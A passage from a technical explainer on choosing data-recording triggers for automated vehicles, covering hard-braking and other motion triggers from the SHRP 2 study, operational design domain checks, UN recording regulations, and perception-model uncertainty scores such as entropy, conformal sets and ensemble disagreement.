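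Regulators are considering a draft from August 2026, summarised in UNECE's *UN R160* (2026), that would also trigger a recording when a car's automatic emergency braking system commands a stop, even if no crash follows. But *UN R160* also reports that at a meeting in April, the expert from AAPC, which represents American carmakers, stressed that the recorder was not intended as a research tool.

Trucks and buses already have a hard-braking trigger, set out in UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 169 de las Naciones Unidas* (2024). It fires when speed changes at more than 3.25 metres per second squared (0.33 g) for at least 0.7 seconds. The total change is again about 8 km/h, but over almost five times as long, so a firm stop at a traffic light can trigger it. The recorder also saves data when the anti-lock brakes, stability control or emergency braking intervene, and when the vehicle comes to its last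 stop.

OICA and CLEPA, the associations of vehicle makers and parts suppliers, object to this trigger for automated trucks. Their *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) calls it an unreliable sign of a crash and too sensitive for storing data over several months. The regulation requires room for only five events, and new ones may overwrite old ones unless an airbag or similar restraint deployed. A week of firm stops could therefore overwrite the one recording a crash investigator wants. An engineer looking for near-crashes would still want a threshold well below the car recorder's.

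Such firings are common in Milan's traffic. Insurers' devices there count any braking or acceleration of at least 3.5 metres per second squared (0.36 g) as an event. La Grotteria and colleagues matched 3,407,876 events to the city's streets in six weeks of 2023, or about 81,000 a day. After allowing for traffic, they found more events on wide streets and near crossings and public-transport stops. If each event triggered a recording, many of the recordings would show drivers stopping for a light or a bus.

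### The SHRP 2 driving study

The fullest account of how well motion triggers work comes from the second Strategic Highway Research Program, or SHRP 2. Between 2010 and 2013, researchers fitted more than 3,300 cars at six US sites with four cameras, a forward radar, accelerometers and other sensors. About 3,400 people drove them as they normally would. The equipment recorded whole trips, and the researchers later ran their triggers on 5,512,900 trip files. They could therefore review footage that an on-board trigger would not have saved.

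The study used a dozen triggers. Reviewers watched the video around the firings and counted a firing as valid if it showed a crash, a near-crash or a lesser conflict, which required less urgent evasive action. The table gives the main results. Its last column estimates the total number of firings by dividing the valid firings by the share that were valid. For braking, this is (626 + 3,950 + 4,680) / 0.22, or about 42,000. The ranges reflect the rounding of the published percentages.

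| Trigger | Threshold | Crashes | Near-crashes | Lesser conflicts | Share valid | Implied firings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 0.65 g | 626 | 3,950 | 4,680 | 22% | 41,000–43,000 |
| Freeway braking | 0.3 g | 28 | 1,500 | 2,746 | 8% | 50,000–57,000 |
| Anti-lock brakes (ABS) | System active | 456 | 1,462 | 2,549 | 4% | 99,000–128,000 |
| Yaw rate | 8°/s each way in 0.75 s | 25 | 61 | 48 | 3% | 3,800–5,400 |
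| Sideways acceleration | 0.75 g for 0.2 s | 218 | 71 | 48 | 2% | 13,000–22,000 |
| Steering | 1 g/s for 0.8 s | 384 | 56 | 42 | 1% | 32,000–96,000 |
| Driver's button | Button pressed | – | – | – | 15% (2,062 valid) | 13,000–14,000 |

Hard braking was the most precise trigger. It fired about once in 130 trip files, and roughly one firing in five was worth keeping. That precision is far higher than the 0.01% in the earlier invented example, mainly because traffic conflicts are much more common than a condition met once in 500 hours. The researchers also applied a lower threshold on freeways by matching trips to a road map, but its precision was only 8%.

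The 22% is probably too high for all braking above 0.65 g, because the reviewers started with the strongest signals to find severe crashes early and waste less time on false triggers. Weaker signals would presumably include a smaller share of real events.

The rows also can't be added up to get the number of events, because one emergency stop can set off both the braking and the ABS triggers and count in both rows. Even a single row can't be read as a list of distinct events. The braking row has 3,950 near-crashes, but the final database lists only 2,705 from all sources. The report does not explain the difference. The researchers joined only firings less than two seconds apart, so a longer event may have counted more than once, and reviewers may have reclassified some near-crashes later.

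The crash column also needs care, because the study counted almost any contact as a crash, including a tyre clipping a kerb. Of the 1,541 crashes it graded by severity, 637 were low-risk tyre strikes, another 633 caused little or no damage, and 271 were serious enough that the driver would probably have had to tell the police. Kerb strikes may well explain why the steering and sideways-acceleration triggers found several times as many crashes as near-crashes. Those firings were valid under the study's definitions, but an engineer looking for new conditions would discard most of them.

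Even with these precisions, it took more than 100 trained reviewers to check the firings and describe each event in detail. While checking firings, they looked at parts of roughly 370,000 trip files, about 6.7% of the total. New reviewers worked at most four hours a day, with a ten-minute break after each hour, because the work demands constant attention.

### What the SHRP 2 triggers missed

The study does not report recall for its triggers. Hankey and colleagues expected that many events went undetected, including far more near-crashes than crashes. They thought the undetected crashes would mostly be minor, since a severe crash nearly always produces a strong signal, though a severe near-crash may not.

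The researchers also drew 32,586 random samples of driving, which they called baselines, to show how common a behaviour is when nothing goes wrong. For example, drivers often check their mirrors shortly before a crash, but they also do so in ordinary driving. Without baselines, mirror checks might look dangerous.

Analysts sometimes found a missed event while examining a baseline, but the sample of baselines is too small to measure recall. The database has about one near-crash for every 2,000 trip files, so even if each baseline had been a whole trip, the full set would have contained only about 16 of the listed near-crashes.

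The driver's button is a better check on the motion triggers because it doesn't depend on how the car moves. Participants who saw something worth reporting could press it and describe the event in a 30-second audio recording. About 15% of presses led to a valid event, though these included conflicts between other vehicles that the participant only witnessed. Some of the other presses were made by participants introducing themselves when they joined the study. Hankey and colleagues give the example of a car that nearly hits the participant's car from the side. If neither driver brakes or swerves hard, the button may be the only trigger that fires.

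### Cutting false yaw-rate triggers

Engineers can keep a sensitive threshold and add a second test that removes some of the false triggers. Sudweeks tried this on data from the 100-Car study, whose yaw-rate trigger was looser than the one Hankey and colleagues later reported for SHRP 2. The 100-Car trigger fired when the yaw rate swung by more than 4 degrees a second within 3 seconds and the car returned to its original direction. Reviewers had to watch 51 invalid firings for every valid one, compared with two for the trigger based on lengthwise acceleration.

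Without the yaw-rate trigger, however, the study would have missed 17% of its 9,123 safety-relevant events, because no other trigger fired in them. Lengthwise acceleration was the only trigger to fire in another 16%, and the time left before a collision with the vehicle ahead was the only one to fire in 33%.

Sudweeks's classifier uses the whole yaw-rate curve from each firing. It first smooths each curve and, if necessary, flips it so that every manoeuvre begins in the same direction. It then stretches or compresses the curves in time so that their peaks and zero crossings line up. Finally, it uses penalised discriminant analysis, a statistical method, to separate valid from invalid curves by shape. After removing suspect vehicles and firings that coincided with other triggers, Sudweeks had 10,950 curves, of which 620 were valid.

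According to the report's summary, the classifier removed 42% of the invalid firings and kept 92% of crashes and 81% of near-crashes. The results table instead gives 94% for crashes and 83% for near-crashes. Neither crash figure means much, because the data contained only five crashes. For the 51 near-crashes, the 95% interval for the share kept is 71% to 92%.

Classification would raise the share of valid firings modestly, from 5.7% to 7.9%. At the rates in the results table, about 515 valid and 6,000 invalid firings would remain. A fleet short of reviewers might accept losing a sixth of the valid events for that gain, but a small fleet looking for rare hazards probably shouldn't, because it would discard real events to save about a minute of review on each false one.

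### Hard braking and dangerous roads

A valid firing in SHRP 2 meant that reviewers saw a conflict. In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) used Google data to study whether hard braking also indicates a risk of actual crashes. They counted hard-braking events during navigation with Android Auto, Google's system for connecting a phone to a car. An event was any deceleration, calculated from wheel speed, that passed a fixed limit, which they do not disclose. Their sample had about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,500 in Virginia.

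The study's braking data all came from September 2025. In that data, 18 times as many road segments had at least one hard-braking event as had a reported crash in the crash data. This wider coverage is the study's strongest argument for using braking, because a local road may go years without enough crashes to judge its safety.

The researchers then compared each segment's braking rate with its rate of police-reported crashes over ten years. They used negative binomial regression, a standard method for counts that vary more than chance alone would produce, and adjusted for road type, number of lanes, ramps and bends. The coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23 (standard error 0.02) in Virginia and 0.02 (standard error 0.007) in California, both clearly different from zero.

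The association between hard braking and crashes is much stronger in Virginia than in California, though. If the logarithm is natural, a segment with twice the braking rate of another would have an expected crash rate 17% higher in Virginia (2^0.23) and 1.4% higher in California (2^0.02). Li and colleagues suggest that traffic, road design and driving habits may explain the difference.

The paper's case study shows how little the California coefficient for hard braking adds once the model accounts for road layout. On a stretch of US-101 near San Francisco, traffic joining from another freeway crosses exiting traffic within about 100 metres. Drivers there brake hard more than 70 times as often as on the average California freeway, and the stretch had more than 80 crashes in ten years. In the California model, a 70-fold braking rate raises the expected crash rate by only about 9%, while a ramp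 multiplies it by about 3.5.

The braking and crash data also come from different periods. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the link can therefore only reflect things that stay much the same for years, such as the layout of a junction. It would not reflect a temporary hazard, such as a badly marked construction zone.

The more important limit for a recording trigger is that the study compares places rather than individual braking events. A road where drivers often brake hard can have many crashes even if almost every braking event there is harmless. The correlation also doesn't measure novelty. The merge near San Francisco is dangerous, but a fleet that drives it every day would soon have thousands of nearly identical clips. A recorder could raise its braking threshold at such known spots and save the space for hard braking in places where it is unusual.

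### Hazards that cause no braking

The main objection to motion triggers is that the vehicle has to react before they can fire. In SHRP 2, a human driver who noticed a hazard braked or swerved, and the accelerometer registered the response. A driverless car brakes only if its software detects the hazard. If the software fails to detect a pedestrian who steps back just in time, the car continues at a steady speed and no motion trigger fires. Motion triggers can therefore miss the failures that engineers most want to record.

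The SHRP 2 results do not carry over directly to driverless cars. Braking may still be a precise sign of danger there, but its recall will be worst for hazards that the perception model misses. A safety driver can partly make up for this by taking over and braking. Near-misses from the side remain a problem in either case, because the other vehicle may do all the braking, and lowering the threshold doesn't help if the recording car never slowed down.

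Motion triggers are still worth having because the data they use takes up so little storage. Acceleration along three axes and yaw rate, each sampled ten times a second, produce 40 numbers a second. At two bytes each, 500 hours of driving would take up about 144 megabytes, less than a fifth of a second of the raw camera and lidar data in the earlier example. A vehicle can therefore keep its entire motion record, and engineers can later use it to count how often a new threshold would have triggered a recording, even though the video is gone.

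Motion triggers also do not depend on the perception model. When the model is confident but wrong about an object, a trigger based on the model's confidence will not fire, but an accelerometer will still register a hard impact, so the event will be recorded. Only the measurement is independent, however, since the decision to brake usually comes from the model.

Motion triggers can also record the opposite error, in which an automated car brakes for something harmless. Suppose a car on an empty freeway mistakes the shadow of a bridge for an obstacle and brakes at 0.4 g. The SHRP 2 freeway trigger would fire, and the clip would show a clear road. Reviewers in that study would have labelled it a "non-conflict" and counted it as a false trigger. But the clip records a perception error, so engineers working on the perception model should tell reviewers to keep such clips.

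## What do checks on the operational design domain catch?

A check on the operational design domain (ODD) compares current conditions with limits the developer specified, and fires when a condition passes its limit. Because it doesn't depend on the vehicle's reaction, it can fire when a car drives into a snowstorm at a steady 100 km/h, even if no motion trigger does.

### Turning a written domain into a running check

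Engineers start with a list of attributes, such as road type, speed and rain, then find a signal for each and set a limit on it. For a motorway system, some limits come from *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane-keeping systems that drive the car until they ask the driver to take over. Drivers may activate these systems only at speeds up to 130 km/h, on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and opposing traffic is physically separated. The table adds an invented limit for rain.

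| Attribute | Signal | Limit | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road type | Satellite position matched to a map | Motorway with a central barrier | Car placed on a parallel road |
| Speed | Wheel speed | 130 km/h | Small |
| Rain | Rain sensor on the windscreen | 10 mm an hour | Spray from a truck |
| Detection range | Distance at which the sensors pick up other vehicles | 46 m | Empty road with nothing to detect |

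Developers can write such limits in a formal language that software can read, as *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) does. Part of the check can also run outside the vehicle. The NDS Association, an industry group for digital maps, describes a scheme in which a server marks each road or lane as allowed or prohibited. The automated system must not operate where the map prohibits it, and elsewhere the car's sensors must confirm that conditions are suitable. An operator could then respond to a restriction like California's freeway ban on Waymo by changing the map.

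Suppose the car is on a motorway and rain is getting heavier. The sensor reads 2 mm an hour at 14:00, and the reading rises by 0.5 a minute until it reaches the limit of 10 at 14:16, where it hovers. The next readings, ten seconds apart, are 9.8, 10.2, 9.9, 10.3, 9.7 and 10.4. A trigger that fires whenever the reading rises past 10 would fire three times in that minute and could keep firing for as long as the shower lasts. Merging nearby clips wouldn't help much, because the result would be one clip as long as the shower.

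*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes the same rapid switching around limits of 250 milliseconds for network delay and 90% for humidity. The usual remedy is hysteresis, setting a stricter limit for returning to the domain than for leaving it. For example, the car could count as outside the domain once rain exceeds 10 mm an hour, and as inside again only after rain has stayed below 8 mm an hour for two minutes. The readings above would then fire the trigger once, at 10.2 mm an hour.

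The gap between the two limits has to be wider than the sensor's normal fluctuations, but a wide gap can make the trigger miss a real event. If the rain eases to 8.5 mm an hour for 20 minutes and then becomes a cloudburst of 30, the car has never returned to its domain, so the trigger does not fire again during the heaviest rain. A further limit at 20 mm an hour would solve this.

### Leaving the domain, nearing its edge and losing the signal

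Most departures from the domain are routine. The United Nations regulation separates planned events, such as reaching the motorway exit, from unplanned ones, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck. A commuter who takes the motorway to work and back leaves the domain by a planned exit twice a day. If the car recorded a one-minute clip each time, at the earlier estimate of 1 gigabyte of raw data a second, the clips would take up 120 gigabytes a day and fill a 2-terabyte disk in about 17 days.

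*Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Chapman, 2022), a report for the UK's Department for Transport on low-speed automated vehicles, recommends that an unplanned exit from the operational design domain trigger a recording. It recommends recording the exit separately from the start of a minimum risk manoeuvre, in which the vehicle brings itself to a safe stop, so that investigators can measure the delay between the two. For example, if rain exceeded the domain's limit at 14:16:10 and the car began its manoeuvre at 14:17:40, the car drove outside its domain for 90 seconds before it began the manoeuvre.

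A trigger can also fire as the car nears the edge of its operational design domain. In the example, it could fire at 8 mm an hour, or at 14:12, when the trend puts the limit four minutes away. Information from outside the vehicle can give more warning. CEDR, the association of Europe's national road authorities, describes cases in which a car is alerted to bad weather, roadworks, a traffic jam or a tunnel ahead and can hand over control in good time. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) notes that such monitoring can start restricted operation before performance becomes unsafe.

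Those restrictions are convenient triggers. The United Nations regulation requires a lane-keeping system to lower its maximum speed when its sensors can't detect vehicles far enough ahead. Its table pairs 130 km/h with a detection range of 150 metres, 100 km/h with 90 metres and 60 km/h with 46 metres. If rain cut the detection range from 150 to 90 metres, a car following that table would lower its maximum speed to 100 km/h. A recording made at that moment shows the model in conditions that it is still supposed to handle but that may have been rare in its training data. The disadvantage is that such a trigger fires more often than one set at the limit of the domain, because many showers ease before they reach that limit.

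When the software loses a signal, it should mark the corresponding attribute as unknown, and the recorder should save a short clip. If the rain sensor fails and the software keeps using its last reading of 6 mm an hour, the car will appear to be inside its domain throughout a cloudburst. Many of these clips will show only a loose connector or a satellite signal lost in a tunnel, but others may show an unusual condition that caused the loss, such as snow or mud covering a sensor.

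### What makes the rules easy to verify

The logic of an ODD check is simple enough to test completely. If it has six attributes, each inside its limit, outside it or unknown, a test program can run all 729 combinations. Each recording also comes with a readable reason, such as "rain above 10 mm an hour", so reviewers can sort clips without watching them.

False firings are rare when the signal is good, as with wheel speed, but they add up across attributes. If each of 20 attributes wrongly showed an exit once in 100 hours, the vehicle would make a false recording about every five hours, still far less often than the 18 an hour from the earlier example's detector with a 5% false-positive rate.

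According to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), a developer of automated trucks that run between depots must show three things to justify the claim that leaving the ODD creates no unreasonable risk: the truck classifies each condition correctly, recognises when those conditions amount to an exit, and responds with a minimum risk manoeuvre. Complete testing of the rules helps only with recognising the exit. For classification, the paper suggests tracking how often the truck fails to detect snowfall in service, which requires an independent record of when it snowed, such as weather station data or a random sample of video.

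### Attributes without a good sensor

Road grip matters a great deal for safety but is hard to measure before the tyres start to slip. The United Nations regulation bases its detection ranges on braking at 5 metres per second squared, and says that cars can't always achieve this on slippery roads. With that braking, a car stops from 130 km/h in about 130 metres, within the 150 metres the car's sensors must cover. On a surface that allows only half that braking, it needs about 260 metres. The regulation requires the system to adapt its speed to the available braking, but an on-board check usually has to rely on indirect signs such as temperature, rain or an intervention by the stability control.

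Rain sensors also measure rain indirectly. They respond to water on a small patch of windscreen, so spray from a truck can register as a downpour on a dry day, while dense fog may leave the reading near zero. A weather service's figure, by contrast, may describe an area several kilometres wide and be some minutes old. Comparing the two would catch some errors, though a sharp local shower would make them disagree even when both were right.

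Software can also misinterpret a correct sensor reading. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists, among the causes of unfamiliar inputs, a module that assumes Celsius when the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit. If an ODD excluded temperatures below 3°C, such a module would take a reading of 30°F (about −1°C) as 30°C, and the check would miss it.

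Maps go out of date, and Chapman notes that their recorded speed limits can be wrong at roadworks or where signs change the limit with traffic. Hysteresis doesn't help with these errors because the wrong value stays constant. The check doesn't trigger until someone corrects the map.

In each of these cases, a car can leave its domain without any sign of it in the software, and may even drive normally for a while. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* describes a system that can still drive but can no longer carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, so that whether it stops safely after a fault could be a matter of luck.

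### New conditions inside the domain

A rule covers only the attributes that someone thought to list, and *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) states that nobody can enumerate every conceivable driving situation. The conditions in the Phoenix pickup case would have passed a check on road type, weather, speed and light. Adding a rule against vehicles towed backwards wouldn't have helped much, because the car would have needed to recognise one. If the check relies on the perception model to do that, it fails whenever the model fails to recognise the vehicle.

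Dario and colleagues argue that in most cases engineers use machine learning because they can't fully specify the operating conditions in advance. A complete written ODD would remove much of the reason for having a learned model. The limits engineers write for the whole vehicle also don't always match the limits of the model's training data.

Hodge and colleagues use a traffic-sign detector built for Europe to illustrate the mismatch between an operational design domain (ODD) and what a model has learned. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's ODD, and a map check could detect that the vehicle is in China. But no ODD check would flag a rare European sign that appeared in only a few training images, because the sign is inside the ODD even though the detector may not have learned it.

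Attributes that are each within their limits can also combine in ways the training data doesn't cover. For example, the data may contain no case of 8 mm of rain an hour, dusk and worn lane markings together. Ten attributes with four levels each have 1,048,576 possible combinations. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* argues that an ODD is too complex for a simple tree of attributes and needs a description that includes the relationships between them. Engineers could then write rules for combinations they know to be difficult, but they would still have to think of each combination first.

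For attributes with a signal, a simple partial remedy is to base the recorder's limit on the training data instead of the ODD. Suppose the ODD allows rain up to 10 mm an hour, but the training data contains almost none above 6. The recorder can use 6 as its limit, even though the car may legally and safely continue to 10. Engineers would then get recordings of rain that the ODD allows but the model has barely been trained on.

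### What UN rules require vehicles to record

Regulation No. 157 requires every car with automated lane keeping to have a data storage system for automated driving. The current version of the regulation, in force since January 2023, lists the events that the system must log:

- the driver switches automated driving on, or ends it with the off control or by overriding the steering, accelerator or brake
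- the system asks the driver to take over, because of a planned event, an unplanned event, a failure, or a driver who is absent or unavailable
- the system starts an emergency manoeuvre or a minimum risk manoeuvre
- the car detects a collision, or its crash recorder triggers
- the system or the vehicle suffers a severe failure

It also covers lane changes, with some exceptions. Each entry needs only the type of event, the reason, the date and the time to within a second, and investigators must be able to tell which software version was running. The minimum list doesn't include images, sensor readings or position. When storage fills up, new entries replace the oldest. A note in the regulation treats 2,500 entries as about six months of use, or roughly 14 a day.

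In the rain example, the log would show a request to take over at 14:16 because of an "unplanned event". A load falling from a truck would produce the same entry. The log would not have to show that the car slowed down at 14:12 as its detection range shrank, because speed reductions aren't on the list. It also wouldn't have to show that the weather kept the system from switching on. If the model misread a strange object and nobody intervened, there would be no entry unless the car made an emergency manoeuvre or hit something.

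The log therefore documents handovers, as intended. The United Nations regulation defines the log's purpose as determining the interactions between the system and the driver. A driver's override might point to a condition the system missed, but the entry looks the same if the driver wanted to take the next exit.

UN News (2026) reported in June that a newer, broader UN regulation on automated driving requires vehicles to record safety-relevant data and manufacturers to monitor performance continuously. The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to member states on July 30, 2026, and it will be adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

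UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document* calls for time-stamped entries for ODD exits, activation and fallback responses, and for continuous vehicle motion and sensor data around triggering events such as collisions. According to UNECE's *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*, drafters moved this guidance into an annex of the new rules. A proposed correction to the draft, summarised by UNECE, would make images mandatory from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after. UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) lists further changes to the recording specifications in June, so the details may differ in the final text.

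An entry for an ODD exit is more informative than one for a handover, because it shows that the car passed a stated limit. But if only collisions and similar events trigger images, engineers would have no picture of the rain, so they would know that the car left its domain but couldn't judge whether the conditions were new. Novel conditions inside the domain would not produce an exit entry.

Developers can learn much more from unplanned handovers by using them to trigger their own recorders. The car already has to detect a handover to log it, so the same signal could save the preceding 30 seconds of camera and lidar data. Reviewers could then see whether, for example, a cloudburst or a fallen load caused the handover.

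### Aviation guidance

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, asks for evidence, including performance monitoring, that an AI system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. This principle alone doesn't determine which sensor data an aircraft should save when it leaves the domain. The agency has proposed more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in notice 2025-07. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply that framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that no certification process for AI-based systems is available yet.

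The ODD of the runway-finding model described earlier limits the aircraft's distance from the runway and its descent angle. A recording rule could easily check these limits because navigation instruments can measure both without using the model's camera. The ODD also requires a fully visible runway with distinctive markings. Without a separate sensor for visibility, the rule would have to check this requirement using the same camera image the model uses to find the runway.

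## When does a model's own uncertainty reveal a new condition?

Most perception models attach a probability to each answer, and a trigger can fire when that probability is low. This trigger doesn't need a list of unusual conditions or a reaction from the vehicle, so it could record a strange object on an ordinary street before anyone brakes. It works only if the probability falls when the input is unlike anything the model has seen before, which often doesn't happen.

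### Scores from a single model

A classifier first calculates a number *z* for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

*q*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The simplest uncertainty score is 1 minus the highest probability. Entropy uses all the probabilities:

*H* = −Σₖ *q*ₖ ln *q*ₖ

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln *K*, when all *K* classes are equally likely. If a model assigns a distant vehicle probabilities of 0.7 for van, 0.2 for car and 0.1 for truck, the first score, one minus the highest probability, is 0.3, and the entropy is about 0.80 out of a possible 1.10. The on-board model already calculates these probabilities, so either score takes almost no extra computation.

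Conformal prediction turns the probabilities into a set of plausible answers with a known error rate, α. Engineers take *n* labelled examples that they did not use for training, and calculate 1 minus the probability of the true class for each. They sort these values from smallest to largest and use the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as a threshold. On the road, the set includes every class with 1 − *q*ₖ at or below the threshold. With 999 examples and α at 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest value. If that value is 0.85, the set for the distant vehicle contains "van" and "car", and a trigger could fire because the set has more than one class.

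These sets include the right answer at least 95% of the time on average if new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. A novel condition breaks that assumption, so the guarantee does not cover the conditions the recorder is meant to capture.

Engineers can still use the method to control false triggers by calibrating the trigger's threshold on ordinary driving. Holding the false-positive rate at 0.005%, which the earlier example needed for 10% precision, would take at least 19,999 ordinary 10-second windows, or about 56 hours of driving. *TCUQ* (2025), a design for microcontrollers, keeps recalibrating as data arrives. That should keep the number of recordings steady as the seasons change, but a week of fog could raise the threshold until fog no longer fires the trigger.

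### Scores from several models

A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same design, each trained from different random starting weights. Monte Carlo dropout instead runs the same image through a single network several times, switching off a different random selection of units each time. According to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), engineers can add Monte Carlo dropout to an existing network, but it often underestimates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of training data.

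Both methods multiply the computation needed for each input. In one comparison in *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), a single network needed about 23 billion operations per input, a deep ensemble 93 billion and Monte Carlo dropout 233 billion, which suggests that the ensemble had four members and dropout used ten passes. The ensemble also has to hold every member's weights in memory. A recorder can reduce the computation by checking fewer frames. If the main model runs ten times a second, ten extra passes on one frame a second would double its load, while running ten passes on every frame would multiply it by ten.

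In return, several predictions allow the trigger to split total uncertainty into two parts. Let *p̄* be the average of the predictions *p*₁ to *p*_M. Then

*H*(*p̄*) = (1/*M*) Σₘ *H*(*p*ₘ) + *I*

The first term on the right is the members' average entropy, which represents aleatoric uncertainty, the noise or ambiguity in the input. The second, *I*, is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model. It measures how much the members disagree and represents epistemic uncertainty. The table shows this calculation for two members that each give the probability that an object is a van rather than a car.

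| Member 1 | Member 2 | Entropy of the average | Average entropy of members | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The first row could be a vehicle so far away that it covers only a few pixels. Both members give the possible answers about equal probability, and more training data wouldn't help. In the second row, each member is nearly certain of a different answer, so the training data evidently did not determine which is right. Only the second row suggests missing training data, but the total entropy is the same in both rows, so a trigger on entropy will also record fog, glare and distant objects. In the third row, both members are confident, and the scores would be the same if both were wrong.

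*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) equates mutual information with a Bayesian model's expected excess error, measured as log-loss, over the best possible predictor. A Bayesian model keeps a probability distribution over its weights. Mutual information therefore estimates how much the model's error could still fall. This is related to novelty but not the same, as the earlier example of the chequered car shows.

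### Does mutual information find unfamiliar inputs?

There is a good argument for preferring mutual information to entropy when familiar data is noisy, as road images are. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) and *Logit Disagreement* (2025) both warn that high entropy may indicate only an ambiguous familiar input. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) found that mutual information detected unfamiliar images best with each of three image collections as the familiar data. But it compared only measures of epistemic uncertainty, so it does not show that mutual information beats plain entropy.

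Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) report a less encouraging result in *Position*. They trained five models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested them on a mix of 80% similar photographs and 20% pictures of house numbers. The house numbers tended to have high total entropy, but their mutual information was not systematically higher than that of the familiar photographs. The two parts of the uncertainty also rose together, so a merely ambiguous image tended to score high on both.

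Aldomà and colleagues also show that disagreement among *M* equally weighted models can add at most ln *M* to the entropy. In the two-member example the limit is 0.693, and a mutual information of 0.637 is already 92% of it. Once the members disagree that much, the score is of little use for telling a slightly strange object from a very strange one.

In driving scenes, poor visibility can also make models disagree. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, ran five object detectors with different designs on a simulated approach to a stop sign. The detectors' probabilities varied more in fog, in low light and when a parked ambulance partly hid the sign. The study measured this variation with a standard deviation rather than mutual information, but the result suggests that a trigger based on disagreement would still record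 many clips of fog. Whether those clips are false triggers depends on how much fog the training data contained.

Researchers have tested ensemble scores on driving models since at least 2020. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) introduced CARNOVEL, a set of simulated driving tasks with roundabouts, hills and odd-angled turns that were absent from the models' training data. Each model in the ensemble estimated how likely an expert driver would be to follow a planned path, and the score was the variance of those estimates on a logarithmic scale. For each method, the researchers collected 50 scenes that led to a crash and examined the score four seconds before impact. The ensemble's variance was a useful warning, but the likelihood from a single model was not.

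A later simulation study, *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), shows that such a trigger can fire very rarely. The variance in the ensemble's planned speed passed 0.4 in fewer than seven of about 700,000 frames (under 0.001%). Most of the spikes among the 100 least certain situations occurred during interactions with other traffic, and high values clustered near junctions and bends. High variance therefore indicated difficult situations, which were not necessarily new.

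Difficult moments may still be worth recording as training data, even at a familiar junction. In *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction* (2025), a model that predicts road users' paths was trained on half of a dataset plus the more uncertain half of the rest. With 75% of the data, it did better on most measures than a model trained on all of it.

### Does uncertainty track errors or human doubt?

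Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, found only a weak to moderate correlation between an image classifier's uncertainty and people's disagreement about what an image shows. They tested eight classifiers on two datasets that several people had labelled, one of faces with different expressions and one of CIFAR-10 photographs. The rank correlation for a single model was 0.24 to 0.35 for the photographs and 0.41 to 0.55 for the faces, where 1 would mean that uncertainty and disagreement rank the images in the same order.

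All eight models gave the same answer on many images that people disagreed about. These images made up 50.4% of the photographs and 33.5% of the faces. Singh and Pakrashi conclude that people should not trust model uncertainty by default in high-stakes decisions.

For a recorder meant to capture errors, the study's counts are more favourable than its correlations. Of the 5,044 photographs on which people disagreed but the models agreed, a majority of the models were wrong on only eight. Among faces that divided people, a majority of the models were wrong on 9% when the models agreed (103 of 1,195) and 36% when they disagreed (497 of 1,376). Disagreement between models was therefore a fair guide to where the models failed, although it poorly predicted what people find ambiguous. But the test images were of the same kind as the training images, so the study does not show what happens in a new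 condition.

### Confident errors

A network can make a prediction with almost full confidence on an input unlike anything in its training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) proves this for a very common kind of network, whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into regions and acts as a linear function within each.

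As δ grows, an image with all its values multiplied by δ eventually enters a region that it never leaves. After that, the gaps between the logits grow roughly in proportion to δ. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives the more likely class a probability of 0.88. If δ grows fivefold and the gap reaches 10, that probability rises to 0.99995, although the input is now much further from the training data.

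As an input moves far from the training data, the gap between a ReLU network's logits can keep growing, which pushes its softmax confidence towards 1. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) proposes a partial remedy, replacing the last layer's fixed weights with a Gaussian distribution. The uncertainty in the logits then grows along with the gap, so the confidence levels off below 1. Camera pixels have a maximum brightness, so a road image can't move infinitely far from the training data. But the proof that confidence can approach 1 still shows that the softmax function doesn't by itself lower confidence as inputs become stranger.

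A strange object often shares features with a familiar one. In the earlier example of a van that the model labels as a car, the van's windows, wheels and lights may be enough to give "car" a probability of 0.98, so a trigger on entropy would miss it. An ensemble would help only if some members had learned to rely on different features, and members trained on the same data may all make the same mistake. A model could also correctly recognise the pickup that two Waymo cars hit in Phoenix, with high confidence, while a separate part of the software wrongly predicted its motion. The classifier's score alone would not reveal that error.

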